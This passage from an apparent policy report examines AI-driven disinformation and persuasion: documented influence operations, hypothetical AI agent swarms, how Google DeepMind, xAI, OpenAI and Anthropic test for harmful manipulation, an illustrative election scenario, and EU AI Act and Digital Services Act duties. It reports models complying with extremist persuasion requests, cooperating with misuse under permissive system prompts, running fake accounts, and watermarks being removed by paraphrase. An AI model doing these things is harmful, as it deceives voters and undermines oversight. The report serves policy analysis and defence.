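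Most of the documented operations fit this argument well. LKM's sites had thousands of articles and hardly any readers, and the Rybar posts spread roughly according to how many followers each account already had. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, most of a chatbot's conversations never touched on the subject it was meant to influence, which is also consistent with the argument.

The researchers who tested the Pravda network add that exaggerating the influence of disinformation is itself harmful. Propagandists overstate their influence to justify their budgets, and constant warnings about disinformation can make people distrust reliable media too.

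### The argument from coordinated agents

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect a different kind of threat from "swarms" of AI agents that work together and adapt to the people around them by imitating human social behaviour. If they are right, the sceptics' distinction between production and distribution becomes less useful, because an agent that spends months in an online group, answering its members and winning their trust, is building an audience as well as writing posts. Several such agents can also make a fringe opinion look popular.

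Parts of such a system already exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that used Claude to decide when fake accounts should comment on, like or share real people's posts. In 2026 the company found a platform, built with Claude, for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts and made each look genuine before using it. Anthropic found no evidence that this operation had spread into authentic communities.

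There are also signs that deceptive conversations can work outside the laboratory, although the clearest case is fraud rather than politics. OpenAI banned a group in Cambodia that used social media advertisements to bring Indonesian men to a flirtatious chatbot. Human scammers and automated messages then drew the men into making payments. The scammers' own records suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI could not verify this. The case can support both sides of the dispute, because the chatbot helped the scammers hold many conversations, but OpenAI thinks the advertisements were a key reason people engaged at all.

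A study of Mali and Ethiopia, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), takes a position between the two. It calls swarms "a plausible near-future escalation" but argues that their danger also depends on local politics. In countries whose languages are poorly represented in training data, models may not be good enough to run an operation alone. The same could be true of some of the EU's smaller languages.

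The evidence so far supports the sceptics on mass-produced articles and posts. The threat from swarms of AI agents is still mostly a forecast, and the lack of detected swarms is not evidence that they hide well. But the sceptics' evidence comes largely from operations that used AI to produce text at lower cost and otherwise behaved like older ones, so it does not show what would happen if agents held thousands of convincing conversations for months.

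### The data that could settle the dispute

Social media platforms hold the most important evidence. They can see which real users viewed, answered or followed accounts that later turned out to be fake. If nearly all of those users already agreed with the propaganda, that would support the sceptics. A platform could test the argument about swarms by comparing how opinions changed over several months in groups that a network of agents had entered and in similar groups that it had not. The EEAS notes that most major platforms restrict the data needed to assess the scale of manipulation.

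The audits use questions that researchers wrote, so they cannot show how many voters ask chatbots about a false story or a polling date. AI companies hold the records of what people ask. A company could publish the number of election questions its chatbot receives in each country and the error rate in a random sample of its answers, without revealing any individual conversation. The researchers who ran the Pravda test ask for aggregated data of this kind.

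When propagandists run open models themselves, only the platforms where the posts appear could measure how far an operation has spread, and encrypted messaging services cannot read the messages they carry.

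## How providers test for and limit harmful manipulation

A signatory of the Code of Practice with a systemic-risk model has to define at least one measurable tier of harmful manipulation that its models have not yet reached. The template in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests that such a tier is harder to define for manipulation than for other risks. For cyberattacks, METR proposes that a model reaches the first tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, problems that would take a median expert eight hours, and the second if it can do the same with 40-hour problems. For harmful manipulation, METR repeats the Code's definition, notes that a company should define a measurable tier, and leaves the tier blank. It also gives example scenarios for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation.

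Tiers for persuasion are hard to set, partly because persuasion has no obvious unit. If a company had set its tier at five points, the chatbots tested by Lin and colleagues would have been below it on presidential candidates and well above it on a drug-policy ballot measure.

### Thresholds in the companies' frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets an explicit threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this "critical capability level" if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially" change what they believe and do in certain high-stakes situations. The change must also be likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind says the level is exploratory and may change substantially.

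Because the level refers to interactions, it is narrower than the Code's definition. Someone who reads an invented story on a fake news site never interacts with the model that wrote it. On a literal reading, a model could therefore be excellent at filling such sites with stories, or at running a network of fake accounts, without reaching the level.

The level is broader in another respect, because Google DeepMind measures "additional" harm against a world without generative AI. Harm that older models could already cause therefore counts, whereas a risk is systemic under the Act only if it is specific to the most advanced models. When the company later decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it does take other models into account, and considers the added risk of its own release to be low if a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already public.

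In the same version, Google introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons and the risks of misaligned models, but not manipulation. For manipulation, the company recommends the same level of security against theft as for its first weapons and cyberattack thresholds. It argues that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself, so the benefits of more expensive security would not justify the harm to innovation.

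OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework now covers only risks that meet several criteria, including that the harm is severe and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, which produce its reports on influence operations.

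This is a defensible way to find propagandists, but it does not meet the Code's requirements on its own. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it must still give the AI Office a measurable tier for harmful manipulation and an evaluation before each release, both outside the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework. The Code does not require OpenAI to publish these in full, so the public framework does not reliably show what the AI Office receives.

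Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion in version 2.2 of May 2025 either. The company said that nobody understood the capability well enough to make commitments about it. As a signatory, Anthropic has the same obligations to the AI Office as OpenAI. The French company Mistral has also signed, but it is not among the twelve developers whose published frameworks are listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That list predates the April 2026 version of Google's framework.

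xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, covers harmful manipulation in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The company describes the danger as models that are "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans", which someone could use for large disinformation campaigns. The card does not state what score would show that a model had reached that point.

| Provider | Threshold | Test | Result | Reasoning |
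|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm (exploratory) | Trial with people, simulated users, outside testers | Gemini 3.1 Pro had up to 3.6 times the odds of a non-AI baseline, below the alert threshold | A model below the threshold poses an acceptable risk |
| xAI | None in the system card | A word game between two models | Grok 4.20 won 8% of games | A model that does badly on a simple test is unlikely to be an advanced manipulator |
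| OpenAI | None in the Preparedness Framework since April 2025 | None required by that framework | None | Behaviour rules, usage bans and investigations deal with persuasion |
| Anthropic | None in the policy of May 2025 | None required by that policy | None | Persuasion is not yet well enough understood |
| Mistral | No framework on METR's list | None on that list | None | None on that list |
| METR's template | Left blank | Two studies of persuasive text | Not applicable | The company should define a measurable tier |

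The companies that left persuasion out may still test for it. But outsiders can compare only two published results, and the tests behind them differ so much that the comparison is almost meaningless.

The vagueness extends beyond manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes OpenAI's thresholds for the risks it does track as mostly qualitative and not clearly tied to specific tests.

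### Trials with people

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a persuasion trial with 610 participants in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a Gemini model whose instructions told it to persuade them of a position and described manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. The researchers measured changes in opinion and participants' willingness to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

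On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people more than the flashcards did. The two models did not differ significantly. According to Google DeepMind, the results were not near the "alert threshold", which triggers a closer examination before a model reaches the critical level.

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20 of every 100 flashcard readers changed their opinion, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47 of every 100 people who talked to the model did so. Google DeepMind still places this considerable difference below its alert threshold. Neither document gives the odds ratio that would trigger an alert, so outsiders cannot judge how close the model is to the threshold.

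The trial is too small to compare models closely. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the researchers could reliably have detected only differences of about ten percentage points or more in a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is no more persuasive than its predecessor. A provider could fix this by recruiting several thousand people, as academic researchers have done.

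The instructions may also not have brought out the model's full ability. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots persuaded best when told to supply many facts. Akbulut and colleagues, who used almost the same design as Google's trial, found no reliable gain from more manipulation. A campaign might therefore be able to build a stronger persuader from the same model than a chatbot given a list of manipulative techniques. The Code requires state-of-the-art efforts to bring out a model's abilities, which for persuasion probably means testing several strategies.

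Trials with human participants have limits that a larger sample would not remove. Participants have agreed to take part and are paid for their attention. Researchers cannot ethically spend six months befriending voters under a false name to see whether this changes their votes. Results from British participants are also weak evidence about voters elsewhere.

If the trials use only typed conversation, they also leave speech untested. For its Gemini 3.5 audio models, Google DeepMind (2026) refers to frontier-safety evaluations of two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Relying on those evaluations is reasonable for knowledge of biology, which does not depend on the voice, but a warm or familiar voice might change how persuasive a model is.

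### Simulated listeners

A simulated listener is a second AI model that takes the place of the person. Simulation is fast and cheap, so a developer can repeat the test on every new version. It also avoids the risk of misleading a real person.

xAI uses a game called MakeMeSay, which OpenAI developed. One model has to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI describes the game as a "particularly simple manipulation benchmark" and concludes from the poor result that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

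That conclusion does not follow, because the game mostly tests a different skill from political persuasion, not an easier version of it. Steering a conversation towards the word "umbrella" requires planning and concealment, whereas changing someone's mind about a tax requires relevant arguments and can work even if the person notices what the speaker wants. Grok 3 did change people's opinions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an ability that a word game could not have revealed. The game score also fell from one generation of Grok to the next while most of the other capability scores in the card rose, which is another reason to doubt that it measures a general ability to influence people.

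xAI ran its tests of dangerous capabilities only on the single-agent version of Grok 4.20, although it also offers a version in which several agents work together. A group of agents could plausibly be better at running fake accounts than one agent, so this omission matters more for influence operations than for the word game.

Google DeepMind uses simulation for a more limited purpose. One model plays a user who has to make a decision, Gemini advises it, and the researchers count how often Gemini uses manipulative cues. The simulated user does not have to react like a person, because the researchers are counting what Gemini writes. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when the researchers told it to persuade and when they only asked it to help. Google saw no sign that the increase made the model more influential.

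A simulated listener is a much less reliable measure of whether manipulation succeeds. It never loses interest or leaves the conversation, and it may be persuaded by arguments that people would find silly. A developer could reduce this problem by periodically running the same conversations with people and checking whether the simulation predicts who changes their mind.

### Willingness to attempt manipulation

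Other tests examine whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for positions on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, and the researchers did not need tricks to get around its safeguards.

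Google's own report on the same model is more reassuring. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and harm to democracy. According to Google DeepMind, they found a low rate of "overtly harmful" responses. The testers used their own automated classifier, which human experts had validated. The two results are compatible if the prompts differed, or if a persuasive essay can be harmful without being overtly so. A provider that relied on only one of these tests would reach a very different view of its model depending on which it chose.

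A willingness test measures whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion, not whether the attempt would succeed. An essay in favour of terrorism counts as a failure of the safeguards even if it would convince nobody. These tests are also least useful for ordinary politics. A model should refuse to recruit terrorists, but it should usually help someone write a speech against a tax, and a propagandist can make the same request. A model that almost never complies on extreme topics may therefore still be useful to an influence operation.

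None of these tests checks whether a model can run a network of fake accounts, the task for which an advanced model's planning and autonomy should matter most. A provider could test this on a closed copy of a social network, with simulated users and moderators, and compare its new model with older ones.

### What public benchmarks cover

A provider could save money by relying on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that anyone can use. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how far six of them cover the model capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. The researchers chose the benchmarks mainly from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google use in their own documents. A language model sorted all 194,955 questions into the Code's categories, and experts labelled a sample of 597 to check the method.

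On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, and 31.2% concerned a lack of reliability. The other 20 categories in the researchers' list, including the ability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive", together accounted for the remaining 7.2%. Three capabilities associated with loss of control, including evading human oversight, had no questions.

The figure for hallucination mostly reflects the kind of benchmark used, so it is less reassuring about false information than it looks. More than half of the questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge test in the style of a school exam. A wrong answer about chemistry can count as a hallucination, but it does not show whether a chatbot will invent a polling date. Only TruthfulQA, whose 790 questions make up 0.4% of the collection, was designed to elicit falsehoods.

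Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to demonstrate compliance. This is convincing for manipulation, because a multiple-choice question cannot measure an effect on a person. But the study does not show that providers are failing to test for manipulation, because it left out trials with people, simulated conversations and the companies' internal tests, where one would expect to find such evidence.

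### An illustrative election scenario

Under the Code, a provider must connect test results to possible harm. The example below uses invented figures to show how a provider could do this for a national election in which 10 million people vote.

A campaign uses a model to send personal messages to 3 million voters. Two per cent of them reply and have a real conversation, which makes 60,000 conversations. Each conversation raises the likelihood of voting for the campaign's candidate by an average of 3 percentage points, and the effect lasts until election day. The number of votes moved is then:

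3,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 1,800

Suppose the provider has set its tier at 10,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total. It also multiplies its estimate by three as a safety margin, because a campaign might tune the model to be more persuasive. The result is 5,400, so the model is below the tier. If only the share of voters who reply changes, the verdict changes too:

| Share who have a conversation | Conversations | Votes moved | With safety margin | Tier of 10,000 |
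|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60,000 | 1,800 | 5,400 | Not reached |
| 5% | 150,000 | 4,500 | 13,500 | Reached because of the margin |
| 12% | 360,000 | 10,800 | 32,400 | Reached even without the margin |

The model is equally persuasive in all three rows. The share of people who reply depends on the campaign, the platform and the voters, and no laboratory test of the model can measure it. Low reply rates seem more realistic, because most documented influence operations attracted hardly any genuine response. But few of those operations tried to hold conversations, so they are an uncertain guide.

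The Code's tiers have to describe what a model can do, so the provider would also need to convert 10,000 votes into a shift per conversation. With the safety margin, the tier would start at about 5.6 percentage points if 2% of voters reply, and at about 2.2 points if 5% do. The model in the example, at 3 points, would reach the second threshold but not the first. A company that publishes a tier in points without its assumed reply rate therefore omits the figure that determines whether this model reaches the tier.

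The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion again. Suppose an older model that anyone can download would achieve 2.5 points in the same conversations. At a 5% reply rate, the new model adds only 750 votes, or 2,250 with the margin, which is far below the tier. A provider that compares its model with a world without generative AI, as Google does in its threshold, would count all 4,500 votes before applying the margin. A signatory has to assess harmful manipulation either way, but its choice of baseline affects whether it finds the risk acceptable.

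Three of the assumptions favour the campaign. A shift in stated support may not change votes, most of the effect fades within a month, and rival campaigns could use similar models and cancel part of the gain. But each vote won from the main rival changes the margin by two, so 1,800 such votes could decide a very close race that would count as safe under the provider's tier.

### The AI Office and the missing figures

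The AI Office and the signatories use a Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code, and it took up the subject of harmful manipulation in March 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce discussed data on real-world use in July. Such data would be especially useful for addressing this risk.

Such data could replace the weakest assumption in the election example. A provider can see how many automated conversations about politics pass through its servers, how long they last and how often the other person stops replying. It cannot see how people vote, but measuring whether the reply rate is closer to 1% or 8% would narrow the example's range considerably.

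The AI Office also needs its own tests, since it would otherwise have to rely on methods that each company chose. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, with a separate lot for harmful manipulation. A common test would be especially useful here, because the AI Office could put models from several companies through the same conversations with people in several EU countries.

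### Refusals, monitoring and access

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many also run filters that block inputs or outputs. In xAI's tests, Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests in ordinary chat, even when users tried common tricks. It did worse in a simulated audit designed to get it to cooperate with misuse. It did so in 14% of the chat scenarios, and in 32% of those where the "system prompt", the standing instructions that set up a chatbot, encouraged misuse. Grok 4 cooperated in 16% of the latter. xAI attributes the increase to the fact that the new model follows system prompts more closely.

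The tests cover harmful requests in general, but the weakness they exposed matters for propaganda. Someone who buys API access to a model can often write the system prompt, and a propaganda operation would normally use that access to connect a model to hundreds of fake accounts.

Refusals have a more basic limit, because each step of an influence operation can look harmless. A request to rewrite a news story in a livelier tone could come from a journalist or from the owner of 70 fake newspapers, and a model strict enough to refuse the owner would also refuse the journalist.

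Account monitoring can reveal suspicious patterns even when each text is acceptable on its own, such as one customer ordering the same story with opposite slants for different audiences or writing replies for 300 invented people. In the November 2025 version of its template, METR added monitoring for large-scale political propaganda to its suggested safeguards against manipulation. Other suggestions are to publish a model's system prompt, to avoid training it to influence opinions covertly, and to work with the firms that build on it, since a provider may see only a downstream firm's account and not its thousands of users.

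Under staged access, a provider first gives a capability to a few vetted users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. METR's template includes identity checks for advanced help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological work, but not for manipulation. This is understandable, because few people need help with a virus, while almost everyone who uses a chatbot sometimes wants a persuasive text.

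A provider could still restrict the tools that matter most to a large operation. It could require identification from customers who run thousands of automated conversations with strangers, or who want to fine-tune a model on records of which arguments worked. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to build the reward model for their chatbots. But access rules only delay a patient propagandist willing to use a front company.

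### Provenance marks

A provenance mark shows that a file or text came from an AI model. It can be a signed record attached to an image, a pattern hidden in the pixels or sound, or a statistical pattern in a text. To put a pattern in text, the developer slightly changes how the model chooses among suitable words, so that a detector with the right key can recognise a long passage. The EU has separate legal rules on marking AI content.

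These marks work best for images, sound and video, which often deceive people by passing as genuine recordings. They are much weaker for text, because short posts contain too few words for a reliable result and paraphrasing with another model can remove the pattern. Many platforms also delete attached records when a user uploads an image.

A mark identifies the origin of a text but does not show whether the text is true. An honest political party may use a model to translate its programme, and lies written by hired people carry no mark. Marks can be more useful to investigators than to readers, because a provider that finds its own mark in articles from 200 supposedly independent newspapers has good reason to check whether a single customer generated them.

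### After the weights are public

Most of these safeguards work only if the provider runs the model itself. Google DeepMind acknowledges that people may be able to remove any safeguards if a model's weights are released or stolen.

| Safeguard | On the provider's servers | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Last until a user finds a way around them | A user can remove them with a little further training |
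| Filters and account monitoring | The provider can block requests and close accounts | The provider sees nothing |
| Staged access | The provider can widen or withdraw access | Ends with the release |
| Marks added to the output | The provider controls them | The user can usually switch them off |
| Usage policy | The provider can enforce it by closing accounts | Depends on finding and suing the user |

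A hosting company might still close a user's account, but a propagandist with suitable hardware can run a model without one. The people behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, for example, could fall back on Chinese models run on local computers.

Developers can remove dangerous chemical and biological material from the training data so that the model never learns it, as METR recommends. Persuasion has no comparable material to remove, because a model learns to argue from the same books, news and conversations that teach it to write. Removing examples of known propaganda might make a model slightly worse at imitating it, but also worse at recognising it.

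The main safeguard left is the decision whether to release the weights. METR's template rules out releasing the weights of a model that reaches its biological tier, but has no such rule for manipulation. Google DeepMind allows an open release of a model that has reached a critical level if the company itself judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Such a release may be right for some models, since researchers and small firms gain a great deal from open weights.

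A provider can reduce the uncertainty by first offering the model only on its own servers. Several months of monitoring, preferably including an election, would show how often people try to use the model for influence operations and how much it helps them. The provider should also remove the safeguards from a copy of the model, tune it for persuasion, and test it, because others will be able to do the same.

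Many of the models available for download come from companies with no published plan for testing for or limiting harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight companies with the Code's requirements and lists a safety framework for five of them, but not for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. If one of these three places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, Article 55 applies to it as it does to Google. But copies people have already downloaded will keep working whatever the AI Office decides.

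## How other EU rules on disinformation divide the work

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the company that developed a model. Others are usually involved before a falsehood made with the model reaches a voter: the firm that built a product on the model, whoever ordered the content, the platform that displayed it, and perhaps a company whose chatbot repeated it. Their duties come from the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, the EU's regulation on political advertising and several voluntary codes.

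A hypothetical campaign begins in spring 2027, two weeks before a national election in a member state. A consultancy working for a foreign client uses a video generator built on a large general-purpose model to make a clip in which a candidate seems to admit taking bribes. It posts the clip through 400 fake accounts on a very large social network. Several fake news sites report the "confession", and a chatbot that searches the web repeats it to people who ask about the candidate.

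| Step | Who has a duty | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the model | The model's provider | AI Act, Article 55, if it is a systemic-risk model |
| Offering the video generator | The generator's provider | AI Act, Article 50(2): mark the output |
| Making and publishing the video | The consultancy | AI Act, Article 50(4): disclose the deepfake; political advertising rules |
| Spreading it | The social network | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 |
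| Repeating the story | The chatbot's operator | Digital Services Act, if the service is large enough |

### Marking and labelling the video

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider of the video generator to put a machine-readable mark on its output, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. This applies to open-source tools too. The consultancy is the "deployer", the Act's term for anyone who uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The consultancy must tell viewers that the video is a deepfake, meaning AI-generated or manipulated material that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

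Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Deployers had no such transition period. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

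The consultancy will ignore its disclosure duty, because a fake confession labelled as fake would be useless. The generator's mark would remain, but viewers cannot see it unless the social network detects it and shows a label. Recitals 120 and 136 describe the marking and disclosure duties as particularly relevant to the Digital Services Act, under which very large platforms must deal with the risks that AI-generated content poses to elections, "including through disinformation".

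However, Article 50 does not require platforms to look for marks. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act lists prominent deepfake labels as a possible safeguard, but a platform only has to use the safeguards that suit its risks. If it deletes the metadata when the consultancy uploads the clip, it may destroy the mark that the generator's provider had to add. Under Recital 136 of the AI Act, a label does not affect whether content is illegal, so labelling a defamatory deepfake does not make it lawful.

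Deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. An invented editor on a fake news site cannot hold that responsibility, but a real propaganda outlet that publishes under its own name can use the exemption, even if its reviewers check only the spelling.

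If some of the 400 accounts are AI agents that chat with voters, Article 50(1) also applies. Their provider must design them so that people learn they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. If the consultancy built the agents itself, it has this duty too.

A voluntary code, separate from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, details the marking and labelling duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports more than 180 organisations on the first list of signatories. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, and Wilson Sonsini advises them to document how their own methods comply. Platforms can recognise marks from more generators when more companies sign, but a propagandist can still use any generator that does not mark its output.

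### Rules for the people behind the campaign

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

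The fake confession fits this ban poorly. The generator makes whatever its customers order, so one can argue that the consultancy, not the AI system, deploys the deception. Even if an authority rejected that argument, it would still have to show that the clip was likely to change votes and that a changed vote is a significant harm. An automated canvasser that deceives voters in thousands of separate conversations fits the ban better, because the system itself deploys the deception.

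The legislators have also added a more specific ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. If the clip showed the candidate in an invented sex scene instead of a confession, this ban could apply to the AI system that made it, whatever the effect on votes.

The AI Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. This class excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a party's door-to-door visits. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, among other duties. The AI Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, so they will not apply in time for the invented campaign or the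 French presidential election due in April 2027.

Even after that date, whether a system is high-risk will depend on its intended purpose. A chatbot sold to parties for persuading undecided voters would clearly qualify, while a general video generator would not. Under Article 25, a firm that changes a general system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The consultancy might therefore become the provider of a high-risk system, but if it does not label its video, it is unlikely to file technical documentation either.

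The regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers sponsorship and targeting. Political advertisements must carry a label that names the sponsor. Advertisers may target people online only with data collected directly from them, and only with their explicit consent to this use. In the last three months before an election, firms may not provide political advertising services to most sponsors from outside the EU. The definition of political advertising includes paid work to spread messages designed to influence a vote, so a message can count even if the consultancy posts it through fake accounts and buys no advertising space. The consultancy's contract with its foreign client would therefore probably be unlawful, but the regulation does not address whether the video is true.

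### What the social network must assess

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires their providers to assess systemic risks every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must examine illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, "civic discourse and electoral processes", public security, and matters such as public health, minors and well-being. They must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service, including through fake accounts and automation, which covers influence operations even if they post only accurate news.

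Under Article 35, they must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Before the election, the social network should have examined how 400 coordinated accounts could exploit its recommendation system, and prepared for it. It does not breach the law merely because one video gets through, and EU law does not make a political falsehood illegal in itself. The network can become liable if it knows the video is illegal under national law, for example as defamation, and leaves it up. If the video is legal, the network can choose other measures, such as showing it to fewer people or removing the fake accounts.

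The Code of Conduct on Disinformation sets out more detailed commitments for platforms that sign it. It began as a voluntary code, and since July 2025 it has served as a benchmark for compliance with the Digital Services Act. Its signatories commit to act against fake accounts and malicious deepfakes, cut off advertising income for disinformation and work with fact-checkers. During elections they run a rapid response system through which fact-checkers and civil society groups can flag urgent cases. X, then called Twitter, left the code's predecessor in 2023. X must still meet its obligations under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, but it does not have to use the code's methods.

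An ongoing case against Meta involves almost the same techniques as the invented campaign. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission accuses Meta of not sufficiently assessing scam advertisements in which AI-generated content impersonates public figures. It also alleges that Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in large numbers. The Commission suggests that Meta verify its advertisers' identities and train its human reviewers better.

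If the Commission confirms these findings, platforms could hardly claim that they need not study the same techniques in politics. But the Meta case is legally easier, because fraud is illegal and causes measurable losses. Even so, the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and still had only preliminary findings more than two and a half years later. Its investigation of TikTok's election-related risks was also still open in early 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. These procedures can improve a platform's defences for later elections, but they are too slow to stop a video that appears two weeks before a vote.

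### When a chatbot repeats the story

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's stricter rules for very large services, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing effects on elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

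According to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts in various ways, including by searching the web. The alternative was to designate it as a platform. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that platform law shields companies from liability for what their users upload. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are other people's content.

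The designation leaves a gap in coverage, though its size is disputed. Stan, citing the news site Politico, reports that a request for the names of local candidates should be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), of AWO, a Brussels agency that advises on technology policy, read the law more broadly in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They note that Article 34 covers a service and its "related systems", and that these may include the chat function. The broader reading seems more workable, because ChatGPT can search the web for one answer and not for the next, and it would make little sense for OpenAI's duties to start and stop within a conversation.

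In the invented campaign, the chatbot found the false confession through a web search, so both readings cover it if the chatbot is ChatGPT. OpenAI would have had to examine beforehand how ChatGPT selects and ranks sources, and whether planted websites can exploit this. The dispute between the two readings would matter if the chatbot later repeated the claim from memory while discussing the candidate's character.

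Designation also allows outside checks. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists annual independent audits among the new duties, although companies choose their own auditors. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, for example data on how often people in each country ask ChatGPT about elections and how many of the answers are wrong. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that OpenAI, which has announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, will have to publish a repository of the advertisements and include its advertising system in the risk assessment.

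### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both require companies to assess "systemic risks", but the term has a different meaning in each. The Digital Services Act lists kinds of systemic risk without giving a general definition. The AI Act defines the term, and a risk must meet every condition in the definition to count as systemic.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
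|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Providers of very large platforms and search engines | Providers of systemic-risk models |
| What they examine | A service, its related systems and how people use it | A model, from development to use |
| Elections | Listed in Article 34 | Mentioned in a recital, not in the definition |
| Link to advanced capabilities | Not required | The risk must be specific to them |
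| Impact on the Union market | Not required | Required |
| Timing | Every year, and before critical new features | Before release and throughout the model's life |
| Publication | Reports on the assessment and audit, with redactions | Under the Code, summaries only where necessary |

The Digital Services Act is stricter than the AI Act on accidental errors about voting, such as a wrong deadline for postal votes. Under the AI Act, OpenAI could leave such errors out of its risk assessment if older chatbots make them just as often, but the Digital Services Act requires it to assess any foreseeable negative effect on elections, however simple the technology behind it.

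The AI Act is stricter than the Digital Services Act about models that few people use directly. If a systemic-risk model is available only to programmers but is unusually good at running networks of fake accounts, its provider must still assess that ability. The Digital Services Act would apply only once the accounts appeared on a very large platform, and its obligations would fall on the platform.

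### Models built into a platform

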